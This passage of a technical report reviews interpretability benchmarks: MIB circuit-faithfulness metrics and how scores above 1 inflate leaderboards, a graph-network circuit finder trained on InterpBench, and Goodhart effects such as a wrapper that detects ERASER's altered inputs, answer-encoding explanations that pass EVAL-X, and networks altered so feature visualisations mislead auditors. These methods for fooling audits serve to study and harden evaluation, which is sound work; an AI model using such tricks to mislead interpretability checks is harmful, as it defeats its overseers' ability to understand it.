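The comparison is harder still because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples than the other methods, which may have hurt its scores. More fundamentally, the columns use different metrics. AUROC measures whether a method finds the prescribed edges, while CMD measures whether the circuits behave like the full model, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other for the same network. Scoring the semi-synthetic model by CMD as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric and how much from the model.

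A method can perform very differently even on two ordinary language models. Isolating Path Effects, a later entry that scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, achieved a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2. For the same task in Qwen-2.5 it got 0.57, not much better than the random ranking's 0.72. Artificial training therefore may not explain every case in which a method's performance on InterpBench fails to carry over to a language model.

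### How the choice of ablation affects the scores

On the known circuit, EAP scores 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with corrupted ones. On the language models, corrupted activations give the lower CMD in all eleven columns. For IOI in GPT-2, the CMD is 0.03 with corrupted activations and 0.29 with average ones. A third version replaces each activation with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. Its results are close to those with averages, at 0.77 on the known circuit and 0.30 for IOI in GPT-2.

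This difference may come from MIB's use of corrupted activations to calculate CMD, rather than from a known model leading to the wrong setting again, as the compiled models did with zero ablation. A method has an advantage when it searches with the same ablation as the test, and Mueller and colleagues found that circuits discovered with corrupted activations score best when the evaluation uses them too. The AUROC on the known circuit gives no such advantage because it doesn't depend on any ablation at scoring time. Average activations may find the right edges more often without this showing up in CMD.

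The toy network with ten edges shows how large the effect can be. Its four-edge circuit leaves out head B, which always outputs 5. With corrupted activations, the circuit reproduces the full output of 17, so its faithfulness is 1. With zeros, the same circuit in the same network outputs 12, and the fully ablated network outputs 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 12/17, or 0.71.

Miller and colleagues compared earlier studies and concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the warning and adds, citing other recent work, that the circuit a method recovers for the same model and task may depend on whether researchers replace activations with zeros, averages or activations from other inputs. MIB fixes one ablation, which makes its entries comparable but also gives developers a convention to adapt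 to. A developer who switches from averages to corrupted activations may rank higher on the leaderboard without learning anything new about the model.

### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for its shared task in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Entrants could choose which models and tasks to attempt, and most attempted only some. None of the entries has a published score on the known circuit, so the results compare the methods only on faithfulness and don't show whether the winning methods find true edges more often.

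*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods. Its parallel version averages the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Its sequential version uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask over the edges by gradient descent. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. For the three pairs that Mondorf and colleagues attempted, the table compares the hybrid with EAP-IG on inputs, the strongest of the original methods overall.

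| Model and task | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, hybrid | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.85 | 2.43 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 1.63 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

On IOI, all the improvement is in CPR. On GPT-2, most of it comes from edge pruning, since the sequential version alone reaches a CPR of 2.37. Averaging doesn't always help. On the multiple-choice task, the parallel version's CPR was 0.79, well below the 1.16 of EAP-IG by itself.

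A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it built a circuit from them. The team recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges with the highest positive scores and the rest with those with the largest absolute scores, and replaced the usual greedy construction with an exact optimisation. Compared with plain EAP-IG on inputs, these changes raised CPR on seven of the nine entries. CMD improved on three, stayed the same on three and got worse on three, including a change from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1.

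Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. They also suggest that filtering out unstable edges acts as regularisation, stopping the circuit from fitting chance features of the training prompts. That would be a real improvement and should help on other models too. The CPR gains are harder to interpret because so many of them are above 1.

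### Scores above 1

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's margin over the wrong one, a third head subtracts 2, and the margin is 0 when everything is ablated. The full model's margin is then 4. A circuit of the first two heads has a margin of 6, so its faithfulness is 6/4 = 1.5. That raises CPR, but CMD counts it as an error of 0.5.

A method can therefore raise CPR by leaving out whatever pushes against the right answer. MIB's procedure encourages this by building the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest positive scores. It builds those for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores, so the same EAP-IG scores can produce a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2. If one part of a model promotes a harmful answer and another part suppresses it, a circuit without the second part misleads an auditor about how the model behaves.

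CPR also favours large circuits. The ten circuit sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but MIB calculates the area on a linear one. Joining the points with straight lines gives these approximate weights:

| Share of the model in the circuit | Weight in CPR |
|---|---|
| 1% or less (four sizes) | 1.4% |
| 2%, 5% and 10% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

A method that perfectly identified a tiny circuit would gain almost no CPR for it. But raising the faithfulness of the half-size circuit from 1 to 2 adds 0.40, even though few people would call half of a network an explanation of how it completes a sentence about Ann and Bob.

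In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the smaller circuits have an average faithfulness of about 7. On average, they move the answer's margin about seven times as far from the ablated baseline as the full model does.

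The method learns a ranking of the components by gradient descent. At each step, it draws a circuit size uniformly at random, softly replaces the components outside the top of the ranking with their corrupted activations, and adjusts the ranking to increase the right answer's margin. Apart from a constant shift and scale, CPR is the average of this margin over all circuit sizes, so the method is trained almost directly on the benchmark's metric. This is legitimate because entries are meant to score well on that metric, but it makes the size of the lead a poor measure of how much better the method is at explaining models.

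Arora and colleagues point out both flaws themselves, noting that high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for low faithfulness at others and that large circuits dominate the area. They propose an additional metric, compactness, which uses the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. Because a share can't exceed 1, overshooting doesn't raise the score. They report that their method does well on this metric too.

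Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tested the leader's released circuits, which consist of nodes rather than edges, on MIB's public test set. They found that most of its lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. They also summed 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs, where a perfect total is 12. Their own method scored 9.1 and the leader 1.0, which are average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge rankings have an average CMD of 0.72. A ranking can therefore come first on CPR and do very poorly on CMD, MIB's other metric.

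Vaidyanathan and colleagues are promoting a rival method, which they trained to find components whose removal destroys the behaviour, so one would expect it to overshoot less. They also calculated a score that removes both of CPR's flaws by capping faithfulness at 1 and spacing circuit sizes logarithmically. Some of their results still favour the leader, which beat their method on this score for faithfulness in MIB because its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. The leader's method therefore does find small circuits that preserve the behaviour, although its CPR greatly exaggerates the advantage.

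CMD has a weakness because it too uses the linear scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two circuit rankings for subject–verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers some of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second recovers none until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both give the second ranking the better score (1.01 to 0.94 on CPR, and 0.05 to 0.06 on CMD, where lower is better). The capped logarithmic score is clearly better for the first, at 0.76 to 0.59.

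### The leaderboard since the competition

Researchers continued to use MIB in 2026, but they did not all focus on the same metric. Arora and colleagues emphasise CPR, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its attribution method. Developers can choose between two metrics, two kinds of circuit (nodes or edges) and any of the models, which gives them several chances to rank first on some measure. An improvement on both metrics is therefore more convincing. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) presents a correction to attribution patching that accounts for curvature as well as slope. On the public test set, the corrected method achieved both a higher CPR and a lower CMD than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings, all except IOI in Gemma-2.

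The known circuit is no longer used in these comparisons. Arora and colleagues compare methods on twelve pairs, all with ordinary language models, so first place on the leaderboard doesn't depend on finding any edge known to be correct. The same is true of the results of the 2025 competition.

The workshop did not announce another MIB competition for 2026. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) instead invited researchers to reproduce established interpretability results. It encouraged them to include random baselines, report effect sizes and test whether the findings hold on other datasets and models.

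## A circuit finder trained on the known circuits themselves

Developers of the methods compared so far use known circuits only to score a method and sometimes to choose its settings. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, published in August 2026 and revised in October, introduces Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), which trains a neural network, the finder, on the known circuits of many small transformers. GCL then uses the finder to locate circuits in transformers that were not used in training.

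GCL therefore offers a direct test of whether a method can learn a suite's quirks.

The finder's practical appeal is that, once trained, it takes less computation than ACDC, which tests edges one after another, or subnetwork probing, which trains a new mask for every model. It needs about as many runs of the model under study as EAP does, plus a pass through the finder itself. The researchers don't claim that it saves computation over EAP.

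### How the finder works

For each edge, the finder receives the sending component's activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt, the contribution each activation makes to the receiving component's input, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. EAP's score is that gradient times the change in the contribution, so these inputs are enough to reproduce EAP. The finder can also learn from the labels when EAP's score is misleading.

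The finder is a graph neural network. It keeps a numerical summary for every node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the summaries of neighbouring nodes, a process called message passing. GCL has to label edges rather than components, so its main version first converts the computation graph into a line graph, in which every edge becomes a node. Two of these nodes are neighbours if one edge ends at the component where the other starts. In the toy network, A→C and Input→C are both neighbours of C→Output, so information about one can reach the other in two steps.

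The exchange is useful because the effect of cutting one edge can depend on whether another is cut. Suppose again that C's output is capped at 15, with a clean input of 4 and a corrupted input of 1. Swapping in the corrupted value on A→C lowers the output by 4, and doing the same on Input→C lowers it by 1. Swapping both lowers it by 7, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects. EAP gives each edge a single score, so it can't represent this interaction. EAP-IG captures some of the curvature but still divides it among single edges.

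The finder gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes the number towards 1 for circuit edges and towards 0 for the rest. Circuit edges are rare, so training gives more weight to mistakes on them. In a graph with one circuit edge and 109 others, the circuit edge has a weight of 109.

Some of the labels may be wrong. An attention head reads its input in three ways, as queries, keys and values, and a compiled program prescribes which of these to use. But Gupta and colleagues point out that SIIT constrains only the head as a whole, so the trained transformer may use a different one to solve the task. They therefore merge the three when they score a method. GCL's developers do the same in the final test, and tried both merged and separate labels in training.

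### Fifty-six models that share eight circuits

A fair test of a trained finder needs test models that aren't near-copies of the training models. When the researchers set out to divide InterpBench this way, they found that many of its models have duplicate circuits. They considered 84 of the 86 models, leaving out two that perform indirect object identification. Forty-eight of the 84 had circuits that duplicated those of eight models the researchers kept, so 56 models, two thirds of the 84, have only eight distinct circuits among them. The researchers also found that one of the released models was defective.

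The duplicates probably arise because many programs apply one fixed function to each item in a list. Each of these programs can run on a single MLP block, so they have the same circuit even though the weights inside the block differ.

Duplicates are a minor flaw when researchers compare methods like ACDC, because the same problem counts several times. They are a much more serious flaw for a trained finder, because if one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the finder can score well by memorizing which positions in the graph belonged to the circuit.

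The researchers used five checks to decide whether two models are related. One compares the programs after standardising the names in them and replacing all specific numbers and text with placeholders. Another tests whether the circuits have the same named components and edges. A looser one ignores names and tests whether the two circuit graphs have the same shape, with matching edge directions and broad types of component. Two models are related if they match on any check, and if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group.

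The checks catch related cases that a random split would miss. For example, InterpBench's Case 39 runs the same program as Case 3 on longer sequences.

The researchers also tried to add variety by training transformers on 30 more candidate programs from TracrBench. Only eight of these transformers passed a test of whether they reproduced their programs' behaviour. The final training pool had 25 models, 18 from InterpBench and seven new ones, and the test set had 16, 15 from InterpBench and one new one. The test models all belong to different groups, but the training models form only seven groups, so training on them is closer to training on seven examples than on 25.

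These checks also matter for the original InterpBench ranking, which used the same 16 models that an earlier version of the paper used as its test set. That version reported that the models' median circuit has one edge. Every circuit has at least one edge, so at least nine of the 16 must have exactly one. These probably include the circuits for tasks that treat each word by itself, such as abbreviating it, reversing it or checking whether its length is odd. The ranking's p-values are calculated as if the 16 models were separate tests, but more than half of them may be nearly the same test.

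### Choosing among 46 configurations

The researchers evaluated 46 configurations of GCL, which differ in how they represent the computation graph, how the finder combines information from neighbours, which nodes count as neighbours, and whether the labels separate queries, keys and values. They tried 18 sets of training settings for each configuration, or up to 828 combinations.

They chose among these by cross-validation. They divided the 25 training models into five parts, trained the finder on four parts, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They always kept related models in the same part. The largest part had eight models, all from one group.

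The winning configuration scored 0.942 in cross-validation. On the 16 held-out models, its mean edge AUROC was 0.903, which ranked 15th of the 46, and its median was 0.946, which ranked seventh. The configuration that came fourth in cross-validation, with 0.931, came last on the held-out models, with a mean of 0.796.

Selection error must account for some of these drops. With so many candidates and only seven groups of models, the winner is likely to be one that happened to suit those groups. But the largest held-out graph also has 1,520 edges, compared with 262 in the largest training graph. A finder that works well on small graphs might do worse on large ones even if nobody had selected it for its score.

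Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because some configurations did better on the held-out models than in cross-validation. The table covers eight configurations that represent the graph differently from the winner. GraphConv and GCN are two standard rules for combining information from neighbours. "Linked" means the finder exchanges information between neighbours, and "unlinked" means the researchers removed every connection, so the finder judges each edge only by its own features. The held-out scores are means.

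| Rule and labels | Cross-validation, linked | Cross-validation, unlinked | Held-out, linked | Held-out, unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv, merged | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.885 |
| GraphConv, separate | 0.893 | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| GCN, merged | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.896 |
| GCN, separate | 0.910 | 0.870 | 0.929 | 0.883 |

These eight configurations averaged 0.892 in cross-validation and 0.907 on the held-out models, so the held-out set is not harder for every finder. It may still be harder for finders that use the line graph, as the winner does.

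Cross-validation was a reliable guide to one design choice, whether to use the linked version. In all four rows, the linked version did better both in cross-validation and on the held-out models. The average benefit was also similar, at 0.034 in cross-validation and 0.032 on the held-out models.

Cross-validation was useless for choosing among the four linked versions, since the version with the best score came last of the four on the held-out models. Their held-out scores differ by at most 0.017, and retraining with another random seed often changes a score by nearly as much. For the eight configurations in the table, the standard deviation of the held-out mean across seeds ranges from 0.009 to 0.037. A difference of one or two places in the ranking of the 46 configurations therefore means little, but a drop from 0.931 to 0.796 is far too large to be explained by seeds.

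So a small suite is enough to determine whether a substantial change to a method helps, provided it helps consistently, but not to identify the best of many similar variants.

The earlier version of the paper contains a second example of selection. The researchers chose which of 14 configurations to highlight after seeing how all of them did on the held-out models. The highlighted configuration had a median AUROC of 0.902, while the one that cross-validation would have picked got 0.876, so choosing after seeing the test results raised the reported median by 0.026. The researchers disclosed this and warned that they could not "have predicted in advance" the higher figure. In the revision, they used cross-validation to choose the configuration. The two versions used different held-out sets, so the rise from 0.902 to 0.946 doesn't measure an improvement in the method.

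### A high AUROC with half the edges wrong

The finder has a high median AUROC of 0.946, but when it is limited to a circuit no larger than the true one, its median precision is 0.534 and its median recall is 0.462. This means that nearly half of the edges it selects are not in the true circuit, and it misses more than half of the edges that are. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all recover more of the true edges at this size, although their AUROCs are similar.

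The two kinds of score can diverge because circuits are sparse. For example, a graph might have 20 circuit edges and 1,500 others. One method ranks 75 wrong edges first and all 20 circuit edges directly below them. Each circuit edge still ranks above 1,425 of the 1,500 others, so the AUROC is 0.95. A second method ranks ten circuit edges first, then 150 wrong edges, then the other ten circuit edges, and its AUROC is also 0.95. But if a user keeps the top 20 edges, the first method finds none of the circuit and the second finds half of it.

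The problem gets worse as the graph grows. If a circuit in GPT-2 Small had 300 of the model's 32,491 edges, a method with an AUROC of 0.95 would on average rank about 1,600 wrong edges above each right one. The ranking would be little help to an auditor who had to inspect it from the top.

Other fields have run into the same difficulty. Menand and Seshadhri (2024), in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, studied methods that predict missing links in networks, where true links are also rare among the possible ones. These methods had a good reputation based on the area under the curve, but they failed when Menand and Seshadhri scored them separately around each node.

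A common response is to replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on the top of the list. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally the better measure when positive cases are rare. It can also unduly reward improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. If a benchmark pooled the edges of all its models, AUPRC might favour progress on models with large circuits over those with small ones. With either measure, benchmark designers still need to decide how many edges a user will actually look at, and they should also report precision and recall at that number.

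Even AUROC depends on which circuit sizes are scored. GCL's main results use ten fixed sizes, the same ten that MIB uses, and join the resulting points on the curve with straight lines. On a graph of 110 edges, two neighbouring sizes are 11 and 22 edges, so the score ignores the order of the edges ranked 12th to 22nd. If the circuit has a single edge, ranking it 12th should give an AUROC of 0.90 and ranking it 22nd should give 0.81, but with the ten fixed sizes both get 0.85.

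The researchers repeated the comparison with every possible threshold for each method except ACDC and subnetwork probing, which had 16 settings each. This time, cross-validation picked a different configuration of GCL. The comparison includes PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks that the researchers adapted to transformers. PGExplainer trains a small network on each transformer separately to choose edges that preserve the output, and uses known circuits only to choose its settings.

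| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| GCL, unlinked | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.819 |

With ten sizes, PGExplainer scored 0.950, slightly ahead of GCL. With all thresholds, it falls well behind and ACDC ranks first. EAP came last in the original InterpBench ranking, but here it is third by median, above both versions of subnetwork probing. Its mean is lower, probably because it does badly on a few models. Fifteen of these 16 models come from the same suite as the original ranking, so the choice of models and the details of scoring can move a method from last place to the top half even on the same benchmark.

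The researchers also measured how well the circuits preserve each model's behaviour, using two scores that don't depend on the known circuits. GCL does worse on these than subnetwork probing, which is at the bottom of the table above. This makes sense, because subnetwork probing trains its masks to preserve behaviour while GCL trains on labels. A missing edge can also harm behaviour much more than it lowers AUROC. If the toy's circuit lacks C→Output, nothing reaches the output, however well the method ranked the other three edges.

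Each method thus does best on the kind of score closest to its training objective. An auditor would choose GCL to learn which edges carry out a behaviour, and subnetwork probing to find a small network that reproduces it.

### Whether the finder would work on a language model

The researchers limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models with known circuits. They call the results preliminary and say the comparison doesn't establish GCL as the strongest method. They don't claim to have shown why message passing helps. Interactions between edges are one possible reason, but removing the connections doesn't rule out others. They also acknowledge that their five checks are not a complete account of when two models are related.

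On the evidence so far, training on the labels hasn't inflated GCL's score. After the researchers separated related models, GCL did no better than ACDC, which learns nothing from one model to the next. The suite may have few quirks that a finder could exploit, or seven groups may be too few to learn them from. The researchers could measure the effect of duplicates by training GCL again on a random split of all 84 models. A sharp rise in its score on the test models would show how much GCL can gain by memorizing related models when the split doesn't separate them.

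The held-out models can't reveal a construction gap, but their architecture is a reason to expect one. All the transformers in the study use Tracr's architecture, which has no normalisation layers. In these models, a fixed linear map turns one component's output into its contribution to another's input, and GCL uses this map to compute its features. Language models usually rescale each component's input by an amount that depends on the prompt. The same map then gives the contribution only up to that rescaling, so the features would not mean quite the same thing.

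Because SIIT can shrink the activations of components outside the circuit, the finder may also have learned to rely on the size of activations, a shortcut that is unreliable elsewhere. To test this, researchers could double the activations inside an attention head and halve the weights that read them. The network would still compute the same outputs with the same circuit, so any change in the finder's scores would show that it relies on size.

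The researchers suggest measuring faithfulness on larger models. A direct test would be to run the trained finder on GPT-2 and compare the faithfulness of its circuits with that of EAP's, because both methods start from nearly the same information. If GCL's circuits were less faithful, what it learned from the labels would have made it worse at analysing an ordinary model.

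## Explanation scores raised without better explanations

Comparing faithfulness on GPT-2 is useful only if a more faithful circuit is also a better explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues tested a similar assumption in an older branch of interpretability in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2024). They raised two sets of benchmark scores, often to near the maximum, without producing better explanations.

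They studied saliency explanations, which mark the words in a text that mattered most to a model's prediction. If a model classifies a film review as positive, for example, the explanation might highlight "like" and "great".

### How a wrapper raises the ERASER scores

ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests an explanation by deleting words and running the model again. Its two faithfulness scores are

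comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x \ e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x),

where x is the full text, e is the explanation, x \ e is the text without the explanation, and f is the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text. (ERASER originally gave sufficiency the opposite sign.) If a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, 80% confident when it sees only "like acting is great", and 40% confident when it sees only the remaining words, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.1.

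The remaining words are "I this movie. The", which no reviewer would write. Hsia and colleagues used this to train a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether a text is complete, an explanation by itself, or a text with its explanation removed. For the two kinds of fragment, the detector also has to work out which label the model gave the full text. They then put a wrapper around the original model:

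- For a complete text, the wrapper returns the original model's answer.
- For an explanation from a text that the model labelled positive, it returns 100% confidence in "positive".
- For the remaining words of such a text, it returns 0% confidence in "positive".

In the example, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 and sufficiency to 0.3, the highest possible values when the model is 70% confident in the full text.

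The detector recognised 99% of complete texts, so the predictions hardly changed. Explanations based on attention or gradients don't change either when the detector recognises the text. LIME, another saliency method, builds its explanations from the model's answers on partly masked copies of the text, so the explanations stay the same only if the wrapper also leaves those answers unchanged.

The table shows the scores on film reviews (Movies) and on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The random method highlights words at random.

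| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
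| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| BoolQ, random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The two scores can't add up to more than 1. Averaged over the three real methods, their sum rose from 0.21 to 0.79 on Movies and from 0.08 to 0.91 on BoolQ. Sufficiency barely changed on Movies because the model was already almost certain about the full texts, which left no room for improvement.

On BoolQ, random highlighting with the wrapper easily beat every real method without it. The paper reports the same result on Movies, but its figures for random highlighting there are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for BoolQ and don't fit the confidences reported elsewhere in the paper. Some scores also appear under two other datasets. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, because the result also holds on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, where wrapped random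 highlighting has a sum of 0.47 and the best unwrapped method has 0.11.

### Hiding the answer in the explanation

Some systems train one network to select a few words as an explanation and another to classify the text from those words alone. The selector can encode the answer in its selection, for instance by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X to detect this. EVAL-X is a separate network trained to predict the true label from randomly masked texts. It isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it should do badly when given only a full stop. It is scored on its accuracy and AUROC (here for labels rather than edges) when given only the explanation. A sharp drop from the original system's scores suggests encoding, and Hsia and colleagues set the cutoff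 at a drop of 10%.

They then found two ways to encode the answer without causing such a drop. Both start from the label the model has already predicted.

The likelihood scheme selects the words in the text that are most overrepresented in training texts with that label. On Movies, where the original accuracy was 92.5%, EVAL-X reached 61.5% with one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. EVAL-X therefore fails to detect the scheme when it selects about ten words or more.

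The query scheme tests words on EVAL-X and selects any single word that makes EVAL-X predict the desired label, which matches the original accuracy exactly. Someone trying to cheat without access to EVAL-X can train four imitations of it on the same data and combine their votes to select the words. The resulting explanations stayed within the cutoff on both scores at 50 words and above.

The likelihood scheme is a debatable case of cheating, since words that mostly occur in negative reviews are real evidence that a review is negative. But the scheme uses only the model's final answer, so the words can't show how the model reached that answer.

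In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) answered this part of the study by formally defining encoding. An explanation encodes if the choice of which inputs to show reveals something about the label that the inputs' values don't. They prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. However, their proof assumes an ideal evaluator that knows the true probability of each label, and a score based on those probabilities instead of accuracy. The query scheme exploits the mistakes of a trained evaluator, so the two results are compatible.

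The guarantee also fails when explanations must be short. Suppose a blood test determines which of two scans predicts whether a patient will survive, and the relevant scan is right 90% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives the true outcome. Showing the blood test and the relevant scan scores −0.33, the maximum. If the explanation may contain only one input, showing whichever scan is relevant scores −0.44, while always showing the same scan scores −0.61. The explanation with the better score encodes, because it omits the blood test that determined which scan to show. Puli and colleagues propose a revised score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for what the choice of inputs reveals. With a large enough penalty, STRIPE-X ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does, but it too relies on trained networks that can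 be wrong.

### Behaviour on inputs the model never meets

The wrapper works because ERASER calculates its scores partly from texts the model never receives in normal use. The model's behaviour on those texts can change without affecting its ordinary predictions.

The problem can affect honest developers too. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) points out that if a model is never trained on masked words, its response to them depends largely on accidents such as the random seed. The paper's remedy is to add masked copies of the texts to the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average but reduced many of the explanation scores. On BoolQ, for example, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations from a random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32, so much of the original score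 had come from the model's untrained response to masking.

This remedy works only if someone trustworthy trains the model, since a cheater could still add a wrapper after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness, under which a test counts only if training prepared the model for the altered states the test uses.

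Researchers have found other tests on which bad explanations score well. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that one test, which alters a language model's input and scores the model's explanation of its own answer, gives a perfect score to a model that always mentions the altered part, whether or not it affected the answer. For image classifiers, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong explanation that can score higher than leading methods.

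### Whether circuit scores have the same weakness

Circuit faithfulness also depends on states that don't occur in normal use. Even if each replacement value is an ordinary activation, the combination may be unusual. In the toy network with ten edges, giving head A its activation for x = 1 while the input is 4 combines two normal values that never occur together.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that a network's behaviour on natural inputs generally doesn't determine how it responds to such interventions. In the toy network, A's output a is always 2x, so C could compute x + a + 5, 3x + 5 or 2a − x + 5 without changing the network's output on any natural input. With the swapped activation, these formulas would give 11, 17 and 5 respectively.

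Whoever sets the weights can choose among these versions, but a circuit-discovery method normally can't. Once the weights are fixed, the response to a swap is a fact about the network, and often a useful one. For instance, if C computes 3x + 5, swapping A changes nothing because C ignores A. The wrapper attack therefore doesn't apply to the usual benchmarks, where the organisers supply the models.

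Sometimes, however, the same researchers produce both the model and the explanation, as an ERASER entrant can. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes models trained with mostly zero weights so that their circuits are easier to find. An auditor may also have to examine a model whose developer has something to hide. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate part of a network strongly, showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the network's normal behaviour.

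A method can also raise its score on a fixed model by searching for whichever explanation scores best. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) uses beam search to do this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, building up an explanation step by step and keeping several of the best candidates at each step. Beam search beat LIME on both scores and took less time. Hase and colleagues found that even random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the highest-scoring one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

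For circuits, searching means choosing which components to ablate. The scores above 1 on the MIB leaderboard are one result of this freedom. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives more worrying examples. Drori trained weight-sparse models and pruned them to find small circuits with a low loss on a task. One task was to continue sentences of the form "when Rita ..." with "she" or "he". Drori then changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, a nonsense task that the model was unlikely to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

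In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of their circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so those circuits didn't show how the model solved the task.

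Gao and colleagues had argued that pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but pruning selects for the exceptions. Gao's team also replaced activations with averages, while Drori switched to zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results are therefore weaker evidence against circuits found with averages, but the switch shows how an honest researcher can improve a score and end up with worse explanations.

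A commenter on Drori's post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. A circuit that works only because certain ablations cancel out would then fail on many of the subsets.

### What a known circuit protects against

Edge AUROC compares a ranking of edges with a list of the true edges, so wrong edges do not raise a circuit's score, even if the circuit reproduces the behaviour through a lucky combination of ablations.

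The list is only as reliable as the interventions used to establish it. InterpBench's training swaps activations between inputs, so its models largely meet the requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* for that kind of ablation. They don't meet it for zero ablation, which may be why zero ablation changed so many answers in Case 4. Ordinary language models aren't trained on swapped activations, so methods that measure the effects of swaps may get a cleaner signal on InterpBench than on GPT-2, which could add to the construction gap.

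A method can also score well against a known circuit without examining the model. The likelihood scheme chose words using dataset statistics, and a circuit finder could similarly rank edges by how often their positions belong to circuits elsewhere in the suite. Benchmark organisers could include this ranking as a baseline, because a method that barely beats it has shown little ability to analyse a network.

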